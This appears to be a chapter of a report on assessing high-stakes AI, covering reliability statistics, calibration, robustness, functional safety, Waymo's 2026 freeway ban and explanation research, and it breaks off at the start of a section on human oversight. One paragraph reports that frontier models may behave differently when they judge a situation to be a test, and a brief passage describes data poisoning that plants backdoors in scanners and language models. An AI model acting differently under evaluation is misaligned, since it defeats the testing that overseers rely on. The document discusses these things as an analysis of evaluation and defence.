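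Suppose a system fails either once in 100,000 uses or once in 1,000, and engineers consider the two equally likely. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the probability that it is the better system rises from 50% to 95%. If the engineers had started at 10%, the same test would raise the probability only to 68%. Knowledge of the physics, inspection of the code and tests of individual parts can therefore greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but only if they justify the engineers' initial confidence, and strong claims remain hard to prove.

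Waymo built most of its record while carrying the public, after it had judged its cars safe enough by other means. The laboratories can't build such a record for the rare events that worry them most, so they have to base their claims much more heavily on evidence from before a system is used.

### Checking a system's confidence

A system that sometimes fails is easier to use safely if its scores show which answers are doubtful. To check them, testers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

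ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a fracture detector reads 1,000 X-rays. It is 95% confident about 600 of them and gets 540 right, or 90%. It is 70% confident about the other 400 and gets 300 right, or 75%. The calibration error is

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05, or five percentage points.

The formula weights the two gaps equally, but one is more dangerous than the other. If a wrong answer does 15 times as much harm as a right one does good, relying on the detector makes sense only above about 94% accuracy. The stated 95% is above that threshold, but the real accuracy is 90%, so a doctor who believed the score would rely on 600 answers they should have checked. The 70% score is too low, but the doctor would be right to check those answers anyway.

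A low calibration error can also be misleading. If the testers put all 1,000 X-rays into a single bin, the average confidence is 85% and the accuracy is 84%, so the error falls to one percentage point even though the detector hasn't changed. A detector that gave every X-ray a score of 84% would have no calibration error, but its scores would be useless for deciding which images to check. An assessor should therefore ask how the testers chose the bins and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

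Developers can often correct scores afterwards, for example by displaying 90% wherever the detector reports 95%. But the correction is only as reliable as the cases it is based on. To show that the label "99.999% certain" is accurate, developers would again need about 300,000 answers with that label and no errors among them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of attaching a score to one answer, it gives a set of answers that will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The simplest version works as follows for software that classifies skin lesions:

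1. Developers train the model, then take n new cases with known diagnoses that it has not seen.
2. For each case they compute an error score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and pick the one in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. With 99 cases this is the 95th.
4. For a new patient, they include every diagnosis whose own score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the one they picked.

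If the 95th score is 0.8, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. When the model gives melanoma 55%, a harmless mole 35% and a wart 10%, the doctor sees "melanoma or mole". A clearer image might leave only melanoma in the set, so the size of the set is a measure of uncertainty.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score among those of the 99 earlier patients. If the new patient comes from the same population, the score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of falling within the first 95, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces larger sets, and a set that lists every possible diagnosis is useless even though it always contains the correct one.

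The guarantee is narrower than "95% certain" suggests, because it is an average over patients and over possible choices of the 99 cases. If many hospitals each set their own threshold with 99 cases, about one in twenty would have long-run coverage below 91%. The 95% also does not apply separately to the sets that contain only one diagnosis, which a busy doctor is most likely to act on. The argument fails if the new patients differ from the old ones, for instance because the clinic has bought a different camera.

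Conformal prediction also requires more evidence for stronger guarantees. To guarantee 95% coverage without listing every possible answer, developers need at least 19 cases, and for 99.999% coverage they need at least 99,999.

### Groups hidden in the average

A conformal guarantee can hide poor results for one group, just as overall accuracy can for the skin-lesion model that did worse on dark skin. Suppose a hospital checks the prediction sets for 1,000 patients, 900 from one group and 100 from another.

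| Group | Patients | Sets containing the right diagnosis | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| Smaller | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The software achieved the promised 95% coverage overall. Chance does not plausibly explain the smaller group's result, because a group with true coverage of 95% would almost never produce 30 misses in 100.

The groups could differ by diagnosis rather than by age, sex or skin colour. Patients with melanoma could be the smaller group, since a dangerous disease is usually less common than the harmless conditions that resemble it. The 95% would then come mostly from people without melanoma, and the failures would be concentrated among the patients whose lives depend on a correct answer.

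Developers can restore the guarantee within each group or disease by setting a separate threshold for it. This produces larger sets for patients for whom the model is least accurate, which is reasonable because the doctor should be less sure about them. But developers have to choose the groups in advance and find enough cases in each. With only ten patients in the smaller group, nine correct sets would be unsurprising if true coverage were 95%, but would also occur about 12% of the time if it were 70%.

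### Confidence in written answers

Uncertainty is harder to measure in language models because they write sentences instead of choosing from a list. Testers can ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is also generated text, so they have to check it against results like any other score. They can also use the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, but these partly measure phrasing. For example, "5 mg" and "five milligrams" split the probability of the same dose, so each looks less certain than the dose is.

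A third approach is to ask the model the same question many times and group the answers by meaning. If a doctor asks about a dose and the model answers "5 mg" in some form eight times out of ten and "50 mg" twice, the agreement is 80% and the doctor has good reason to look the dose up. But agreement shows only that the model is consistent. A model that learned an outdated guideline may give the same wrong dose ten times out of ten, and the doctor would get no warning from this method.

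Long answers need a confidence score for each claim as well as for the whole answer. If a summary of a patient's record contains 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that the whole summary is right is about 67%.

A hospital can also let the model answer only when agreement is high. Suppose the model would get 100 of 1,000 dosing questions wrong if it answered them all. With a strict threshold, it might answer 700 with 14 errors and pass the other 300, including the 86 it would have gotten wrong, to a pharmacist. The error rate among its answers falls from 10% to 2%. The 14 errors are more dangerous than the 86, though, because high agreement gives staff no reason to check them.

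## Robustness, security and safe failure

Confidence scores cannot reveal every error, so a high-stakes system must also handle changed conditions, resist attacks and do little harm when it fails. Definitions of trustworthy AI often group these abilities together, but a system can have one without the others.

| Property | Meaning | An example that has it but lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to natural change | Performance holds up when conditions change by chance | A face-recognition gate works in any light, but an altered photo fools it |
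| Robustness to attack | Performance holds up when someone tries to cause errors | A road-sign reader copes with stickers designed to fool it, but not with fog |
| Resilience | The system recovers after a disruption | Call-ranking software crashes in every network fault, but is back within a minute |
| Graceful degradation | Essential functions continue at a reduced level | A grid controller that loses its forecasts balances supply by simple rules, but cannot return to normal without an engineer |
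| Fail-safe behaviour | A fault leads to a harmless state | A factory robot stops safely at any odd sensor reading, but this happens ten times a day |

Security is broader than robustness to attack. It also covers, for example, a thief who copies a model without changing any of its answers.

Shutting down after a fault is not always safe, as the example of the pumping station that supplies a hospital showed. Software that monitors for nuclear tests provides no protection while it is off, so it has to alert someone if it shuts down after a fault.

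### What a robustness claim has to state

The word "robust" tells a buyer almost nothing by itself. A testable claim names a performance measure M, the largest acceptable loss L and the set of changes C that the system has to withstand. If M₀ is normal performance and M(c) is performance under a change c, the claim is

M(c) ≥ M₀ − L for every change c in C.

The claim is empty if it leaves out any of the three. Suppose a hospital tests a fracture detector on 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show a fracture. On sharp images, it finds 48 of the fractures and raises 40 false alarms, so it is right 95.8% of the time. On blurred images from a portable machine, it finds only 30 but raises 20 false alarms, so it is right 96% of the time. Judged by accuracy, the detector appears robust to blur, even though the share of fractures it finds falls from 96% to 60%.

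The acceptable loss depends on how many people it affects. A fall of two percentage points means one more missed fracture among these 50 patients, but 100 more in a hospital network that sees 5,000 fractures a year.

The set of changes is the hardest part to specify, because changes can combine. A detector may handle blur or poor contrast alone but fail when an image has both. Testing every combination of ten conditions at five levels each would require almost 10 million tests.

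Attacks also require a different calculation from natural changes. Suppose a face-recognition gate works in 99 out of 100 equally common kinds of lighting. Ordinary visitors meet the bad lighting 1% of the time, so the average performance of 99% is a reasonable summary. An attacker who discovers the bad lighting can use it every time, so the relevant figure is the minimum of M(c) over all the changes the attacker can make, which here is zero.

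### Work at Oak Ridge and Georgia Tech

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) study attacks at two points in a model's life. One is training, when an attacker can poison the data. According to ORNL, an attacker can create a back door for malicious programs by slipping similar ones into the data that teaches a scanner what legitimate software looks like. In a published paper, Edmon Begoli's team poisoned language models so that they misclassified certain texts.

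Ordinary testing can easily miss such a back door. If the only malicious files the scanner lets through are those carrying a mark the attacker chose, it could classify 10,000 other files correctly and still be useless against that attacker. A robustness claim should therefore also cover changes to the training data.

An evasion attack alters a model's input rather than the model itself, as Begoli did with the passport photo that misled a biometric system. According to Begoli, human traffickers already use this technique. Having a border officer check the photo might not help much, because the altered photo still looks like the person carrying it. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but ORNL does not give success rates, so they do not measure how robust any particular system is.

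The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) and the US National Security Agency are developing measures of robustness for uses in which a single error could be catastrophic. Their goal is to show mathematically that a model will give the expected outputs within a certain range of input conditions (GTRI, 2024). Such a claim would at least specify which input changes it covers. GTRI's announcement describes aims and methods but gives no robustness scores.

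Good performance under normal conditions is a poor guide to robustness. Some older programs for identifying fish did well on a picture of a fisherman holding a trout, but they relied on the hands and the water in the background, and might have failed on a picture of a trout on a kitchen table. Researchers are working on a way to reduce the influence of such features without removing it completely, but developers first have to notice which features a model depends on too heavily.

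GTRI also sends inputs that don't suit one model to another that can handle them, and says that choosing the right model can reduce false positives "dramatically". But a component has to recognise unsuitable inputs, and if it fails, the wrong model will process them as usual.

### Putting a simpler safety function around the AI

Engineers have long protected people from complicated machinery by adding a simpler device that limits it or shuts it down. The discipline of functional safety covers the part of a machine's safety that depends on such protective systems working correctly. A safety function is "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" with respect to a specific hazardous event.

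ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions:

- **AI inside the safety function.** A camera system learns to recognise people and stops a robot when someone comes too close. It may tell a person from a trolley better than a simple sensor would, but people's safety now depends on the AI.
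- **A non-AI safety function around equipment that AI controls.** AI moves the robot, and a conventional sensor cuts the power when anything comes too close.
- **AI as a tool for designing the safety function.** AI helps to write the sensor's software, which engineers can inspect and test before anyone relies on it.

Some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI. ISO and IEC's report gives reasons for caution. Engineers usually build a safety function from a specification, whereas data largely determines what a learned function does. Training that reinforces common cases can also steer a model away from rare but real behaviour. If the model keeps learning in service, it gradually moves away from the version engineers tested.

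A non-AI safety function avoids much of this difficulty. For a robot arm, engineers could build one as follows:

1. They identify a hazardous event, such as the arm hitting a worker.
2. They choose a safe state, in this case a stationary arm.
3. They find a simple sign of danger that a sensor can measure without AI, such as the distance to the nearest moving object.
4. They calculate when the arm has to stop. If a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the worker covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres in that time. The sensor must therefore cut the power before anyone comes within 0.8 metres of the arm's reach, plus a margin.
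5. They connect the sensor directly to the power supply, so that the AI cannot overrule it.
6. They test it by deliberately triggering it, including while the AI is commanding the arm to move.

None of these steps requires anyone to understand the AI. The developer can retrain it every month without repeating the whole safety case, as long as the arm's reach and stopping time stay the same. ISO/IEC covers alternatives to shutting down, including a supervising function that keeps behaviour within set limits, such as a maximum speed, and mechanisms that detect a problem and switch to another controller.

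The benefit is easy to estimate. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error at a rate a, the safety function detects a share d of those errors, and its response works in a share f of the cases it detects. The rate of dangerous errors that remain is

a × (1 − d × f).

With one error per 1,000 hours and 99% for both d and f, this rate is about one per 50,000 hours. Engineers can test the safety function by staging errors instead of waiting for rare ones. The calculation assumes that no single cause disables both the AI and the safety function. If they share a camera, mud on the lens could cause both to fail.

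This approach works only when recognising danger is easier than doing the AI's job. A distance sensor can protect workers from a robot without being able to plan the robot's movements. But no simple device can identify the fractures that a hospital's AI detector has missed, because such a device would make the detector unnecessary.

An attacker might also exploit the safety function itself. Anyone who learned that a reflective jacket stops the robot could halt the factory without tampering with the AI. TS 22440, the series of technical specifications that will succeed TR 5469, will include general guidance on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3, which gives examples of how to apply the guidance, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

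### When stopping is dangerous

In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force Secretary, spent an hour in an F-16 fighter that AI was flying, according to ORNL. A safety function that simply switched off the controls would have killed him. An aircraft reaches a safe state only after it has landed, so something has to keep flying it until then.

A simple autopilot could take over from the AI and hold the aircraft level. This gains time, but the fuel eventually runs out, and an aircraft flying level can still hit a mountain. The fallback therefore also has to avoid the ground, find a runway and land, which makes it much more complicated than a switch. Another option is to hand control to a pilot, if one is on board and ready to take over.

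Engineers can also install several controllers and let them vote. Suppose each of three controllers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least two fail is about 3 in a million. But if 5% of each controller's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a gap in their training data, the chance that such a cause makes all three fail is 50 in a million. Three copies of one model therefore provide much less protection than they seem to, and controllers that work on different principles are better.

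Failing safely can be even harder in medical treatment, because different problems may require opposite actions. Suppose AI sets the dose on an insulin pump. If the patient's blood sugar is falling dangerously low, the pump should stop. If the glucose sensor has failed, a long stop could kill a patient whose body makes no insulin, so the pump should return to a steady dose that a doctor chose in advance. If the sensor fails while the patient's sugar is already low, even the steady dose may be harmful, and designers can only have the pump take the less dangerous action and sound an alarm.

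False alarms also matter much more when the fallback carries a risk. If a monitor needlessly takes control from the AI once every ten hours, and one takeover in 100 ends in an accident, it causes one accident per 1,000 hours. The AI in the earlier calculation would cause as many with no monitor. For a robot arm, needless stops mostly cost money, so engineers can make the sensor very sensitive. For an aircraft or a patient, they need evidence about the fallback as well as the AI, and evidence that the monitor doesn't trigger the fallback too often.

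### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Driverless cars fall between these cases. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but can be deadly on a freeway, as the crash behind the stationary Waymo near the Golden Gate Bridge showed. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways over a different problem. The cars kept driving into places where they should not have been.

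On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from California freeways on 11 November. It found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers were present, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports.

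Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that in June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars whose software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo paused freeway rides and brought them back gradually from late July, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none of the eleven led to a collision or injury.

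Waymo's excellent crash record is compatible with the DMV's finding because it comes from surface streets, where operating conditions are different. The record also counts only crashes, so it omits cases where a car drives through a work zone and narrowly misses everyone. Eleven incidents without a collision do not show that the mistake is harmless. Even if the incidents were independent, they would be consistent with a collision in almost one case in four.

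The incidents also show that software errors can come in groups. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, but one driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver likely to repeat it. Waymo's cars share their software, and on 5 November three of them made the same mistake at the same closure. An average failure rate hides this clustering, which could be disastrous for a road crew.

Lane closures are an ordinary part of freeway driving, even if a developer considers them outside the system's operating conditions. A limit on operating conditions protects people only if the system can tell when it is about to cross that limit and then responds safely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator about an earlier Waymo recall, cars on faster roads "may slow but not stop" when they detect a lane that may be too deeply flooded to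 cross.

A conventional safety function would struggle to keep the cars out of closed lanes, because it would have to recognise cones, signs and police instructions, which is a large part of what the AI does. Keeping the cars off freeways altogether is a much simpler rule that needs only a map. Waymo chose this rule as the interim remedy when it recalled 4,488 cars in November. It works because the cars can still use other streets, but it gives up all freeway service to avoid one kind of failure.

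The ban may reduce safety as well as convenience, since some passengers will now travel on freeways with human drivers. Nobody can tell whether it saves lives overall without comparing how Waymo's cars and human drivers perform on freeways. The DMV was still right to make Waymo supply the evidence, because the first fix had failed, Waymo has the data, and the workers in the closed lanes never agreed to take part in a trial. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would need to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand.

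To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This condition has no pass mark. The DMV could set one by specifying the share of closures the cars must avoid and the kinds of signs, lighting and weather the tests must include. About 300 staged closures without an incursion would show that the cars avoid at least 99% of similar ones. If the fleet met 1,000 closures a month, a 99% rate would still allow ten incursions a month.

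Staged tests are good evidence only if a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. This is becoming harder to assume for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because they increasingly classify situations as tests and may behave differently when they do. Testers can vary the lighting, the wording or the attack, but they can't easily observe how such a model behaves when it classifies a situation as real use.

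## Transparency and explanation

If a model may behave differently in a test than in real use, testers have good reason to examine how it reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. Definitions of trustworthy AI include this requirement under several names, and the evidence needed differs for each.

### What happened, how and why

NIST separates transparency (what happened in a system), explainability (how it reached a decision) and interpretability (why, including what the output means for the user). Suppose software puts a heart-attack call at the back of an emergency queue. A log of which version ranked the call, when, and from what recording provides transparency. A description of the mechanism, such as a speech recogniser that feeds a scoring model, provides explainability. For interpretability, someone has to be able to say that the call scored low because the caller mentioned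 tiredness but not chest pain.

An organisation can supply one of these without the others. It might keep complete logs of a model that nobody understands, or publish a system's full design but have no record of a particular decision. NIST adds that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is accurate or fair.

Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that explainability and interpretability differ technically, but they group both under transparency because both improve the user's mental model, meaning the user's picture of how the system works and what it will do. The measure of success is then how accurate that picture is, so the top level of their maturity model requires tests with users. By this standard, a long technical manual achieves little if call-takers who have read it still can't predict which calls the software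 underrates. Grouping the two properties suits users better than accident investigators, who need facts about the mechanism whether or not any user understood it.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Some models are simple enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Anyone can see that it predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old with two prior offences, and why. Rudin calls such models "interpretable", but NIST uses that word differently, so "readable" is clearer here.

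Nobody can read a large neural network directly, so developers often add an explanation afterwards. The explanation may be a simpler model that imitates the network, a heat map over an image, or a paragraph of text. Rudin argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original model.

Suppose a simple model is used to explain a network and reproduces 900 of the network's 1,000 outputs. If the network makes 50 errors, all 50 could be among the 100 outputs that the simple model fails to reproduce. It would then fail in every case where someone needed an explanation. Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models work in the same way. The news organisation ProPublica built a model that imitated COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The imitation used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending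 on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

Heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the map for labelling a picture "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for labelling that picture "transverse flute". Language models can produce a fluent reason for almost any answer, but Steinmetz and colleagues note that these explanations often lack "process consistency", meaning they don't match the procedure that produced the output.

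### The dispute over opaque models

Rudin's case against opaque models in high-stakes decisions has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who make or review these decisions need to see how a model works, so that they can find its faults and add facts it lacks.
2. An explanation added to an opaque model will sometimes be wrong about that model.
3. A wrong explanation misleads users and gives developers a second model to troubleshoot.
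4. A readable model is usually about as accurate.
5. Developers should therefore use readable models.

COMPAS shows why judges may need to add facts to a model's output. It doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh that separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, yet its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of the readable rules. This is limited evidence about opaque machine-learning models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and its owner's secrecy is the main reason it is opaque. But Rudin also reports that standard machine-learning methods do about as well as readable ones at predicting reoffending.

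The best-known argument against requiring explanations comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies mood. They accept both because experience and trials show that the drugs work. Relying on plausible explanations has also caused harm. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed a theory that this would prevent recurrence, until trials refuted it.

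On this view, testing can show that a diagnostic model works even if nobody understands how, provided that doctors use it only for the task it was tested on. Suppose an opaque model finds 95% of cancers and an interpretable one finds 93%. The interpretable model would miss 20 more cancers in every 1,000 patients who have one. Some writers have therefore called a preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends the preference against this charge.

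The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Rudin's proposed rule would ban an opaque model only where a readable one performs equally well, so no patient would lose a diagnosis because of the ban. The medical argument applies only where the readable model performs worse. The two sides still disagree about how often that happens and how far a trial can substitute for understanding.

Trials of AI models are not fully comparable to drug trials, because aspirin's chemistry is the same in every hospital but a model's accuracy may not be. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's bones or lungs. The network would benefit from this shortcut in a test at the same hospital, but might get much worse results at a hospital that labelled its images differently. Defenders of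 opaque models can demand tests at many hospitals, but somebody has to think of the difference that matters, and looking inside the model may reveal it sooner. Rudin concedes that even an explanation added afterwards would have exposed this fault.

A well-known pneumonia model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, which was true because hospitals gave them intensive care. The model's forecasts were right for patients given the care they usually received, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. A doctor reading the model could have noticed this problem without a trial, which could have revealed it only by harming someone.

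#### Tabular data and today's large models

The claim that readable models are about as accurate as opaque ones is plausible for tabular data, such as ages, test results and counts of earlier offences. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models let the team correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. But even a small difference in accuracy can matter when lives are at stake. Rudin's milder proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are, so that whoever approves the system would at least see the difference.

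The claim fails for today's large models, because no set of rules short enough to read can summarise a patient's record or transcribe a panicked caller's speech. Rudin already accepted in 2018 that deep learning had major advantages on images, though she expected that developers could build some interpretability into such models. But her warning about unfaithful explanations applies more strongly to language models, because their explanations are so fluent.

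Developers can sometimes divide the work between a large model and a readable rule. For example, the model could extract facts from an emergency call, such as "not breathing", and the rule could rank the call from those facts. A supervisor could then check the rule and compare the facts with the recording, but couldn't see how the model extracted them.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

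People who demand explanations from AI assume that users can use them to tell right outputs from wrong ones. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles. People who had AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help. Compared with people who had the AI's advice alone, the gain was 0.09 standard deviations, across 7,706 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one with the advice alone about 52.5% of the time. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

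Better scores also don't prove that people are catching errors. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, and people follow a share f of its right answers and override a share o of its wrong ones, then on a yes-or-no task their accuracy is

a × f + (1 − a) × o.

When the AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often raises this total, even if it gives them no information about the case they are deciding.

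In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from GPT-5.1, using cars chosen so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that chance could easily explain. Weighting these shares by how often the advice was right or wrong, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 65.4%, and all of the gain came from greater agreement with the advice. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every answer.

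In the same experiment, some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. Mishra and colleagues arranged the cases so that agreement between these verdicts did not indicate whether the advice was right. People still found agreement persuasive, and those who saw the separate verdicts overrode 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% among those who didn't.

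#### Results with doctors

Evaluating used cars is a low-stakes task for amateurs, and specialists might do better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

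Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but their data support this only weakly. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate (80% against 75%), so the radiologists had better advice to follow. When the diagnosis was wrong, they followed it 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time without it. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists did worse with lists of five possible diagnoses, following a wrong first suggestion at least 63% of the time.

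Other medical results are mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heat map, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a clearer benefit among 76 dermatologists. Their overall accuracy rose from 79.9% with AI alone to 82.7% with explanations, a gain of 0.29 standard deviations, although 20 of them became less accurate.

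Medical training seems to protect people from being persuaded by an AI's mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a skin-disease study with nearly 800 participants, in which persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker among clinicians. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians in the study did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. A hospital that gives patients and doctors the same explanation should therefore expect it to affect them differently.

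#### What makes an explanation useful

An explanation can improve a decision only if it tells people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments on this basis. Explanations helped people spot deceptive texts, which they find hard to do alone. But explanations were little help in judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what readers could already see.

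Showing people evidence they can check seems safer than giving them a polished argument. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations built from relevant passages did not increase people's reliance on wrong advice, compared with giving no explanation. This is a modest success, since avoiding an increase in that reliance is less useful than helping people catch errors, and a system could still mislead people by quoting selectively.

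Explaining an AI's general logic may be more useful than giving a reason for each answer. In two experiments with domain experts, *Knowing (Not) to Know* found that such an explanation helped them better judge their own ability and choose which tasks to hand to the AI. They benefited mainly when they learned that the AI's logic differed from their own. For example, a radiologist who knows that a detector ignores the patient's history can watch for cases where the history matters.

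### Internal workings and written reasoning as evidence

An assessor who approves a system has more time than a busy doctor and can examine the model itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Steinmetz and colleagues consider one of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, promising. It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers record the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers x, for many inputs.
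2. They train a second network to rebuild each x from a large dictionary of patterns d, using only a few at a time: x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ, where most of the a's are zero.
3. They look at which inputs activate a pattern and give it a label. Researchers have found patterns for "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "vulnerable code" in this way.
4. They strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the output changes as the label predicts.

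The last step provides the best evidence because it tests cause and effect. If suppressing a pattern for the word "portable" changed an X-ray model's diagnoses, its developers would know that the model was using the label. But a person named the pattern, and the name may fit only some of the inputs that activate it. The dictionary also rebuilds the model's activity only approximately, and what it leaves out may matter. Like other searches for failures, the method can therefore reveal a shortcut but can't rule one out. Steinmetz and colleagues warn that some high-stakes tasks need insight into mechanisms that may still be "on the horizon of current research".

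Written reasoning is much easier to obtain, and people can find mistakes in it under good conditions. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in short pieces of reasoning by GPT-5 and asked 50 participants to find them. With plain step-by-step text, participants picked the right step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct texts. With the most popular format, which sets out a plan first, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, so users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a format. The texts averaged about four steps, which makes these results weak evidence about reasoning that runs to many pages. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's answer were less likely to detect flaws in the reasoning behind it.

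A model's written reasoning may leave out what decided its answer, so finding an error in that reasoning doesn't necessarily show how the model reached the answer. A tester can alter a step in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer never changes, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

A model's written reasoning is most useful when people can check the argument without relying on the model. Suppose a model recommends 300 mg of a drug for a child because the child weighs 20 kg and the guideline is 15 mg per kilogram. A pharmacist can check the weight, the guideline and the multiplication, regardless of how the model actually calculated the dose. People can't check a forecast that an ageing weapon part will last another 20 years in this way.

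### When accuracy is not enough

A person who contests a decision needs an explanation even if the system is usually right, because an overall success rate doesn't show whether the system was right in that person's case. Rudin reports that typing errors are common in COMPAS forms and sometimes determine who gets bail. If each of 130 entries had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

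To challenge the result, a defendant has to see the entries and know which of them affected the score. NIST also considers transparency often necessary for redress. An explanation written after the decision may not help. For example, telling a loan applicant that $1,000 less debt would have changed the decision doesn't reveal whether the lender recorded their debt correctly.

Developers looking for a fault don't need a completely faithful explanation, because they can test the guesses it suggests. For example, when an update lowers a fracture detector's accuracy, the test score shows the drop but not its cause. If a heat map keeps highlighting the corner of the image, the detector may be relying on something there, and developers can check by covering the corner.

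After an accident, investigators need to find the cause, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a repair has removed it or whether other models share it. During the 2018 California wildfires, a proprietary BreezoMeter model used by Google rated the air as "good" while other models showed dangerous pollution and people found ash on their cars. Rudin expects that outsiders will never learn why. The Waymos that drove into closed freeway lanes might have failed to detect the cones, or detected them and planned a path between them anyway, and each fault would need a different repair. Investigators could replay the recorded scene with the cones moved or a sign made clearer and see whether the car still entered the lane, but only if the company had kept the sensor data and the exact version of the software.

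## Human oversight

Human oversight of an AI system aims to prevent harm, or at least to stop it spreading, whereas accident investigation starts after the harm has happened. The phrase "human in the loop", which many people find reassuring, covers several arrangements that protect people to very different degrees.

### Forms of oversight

| Form | What it means | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
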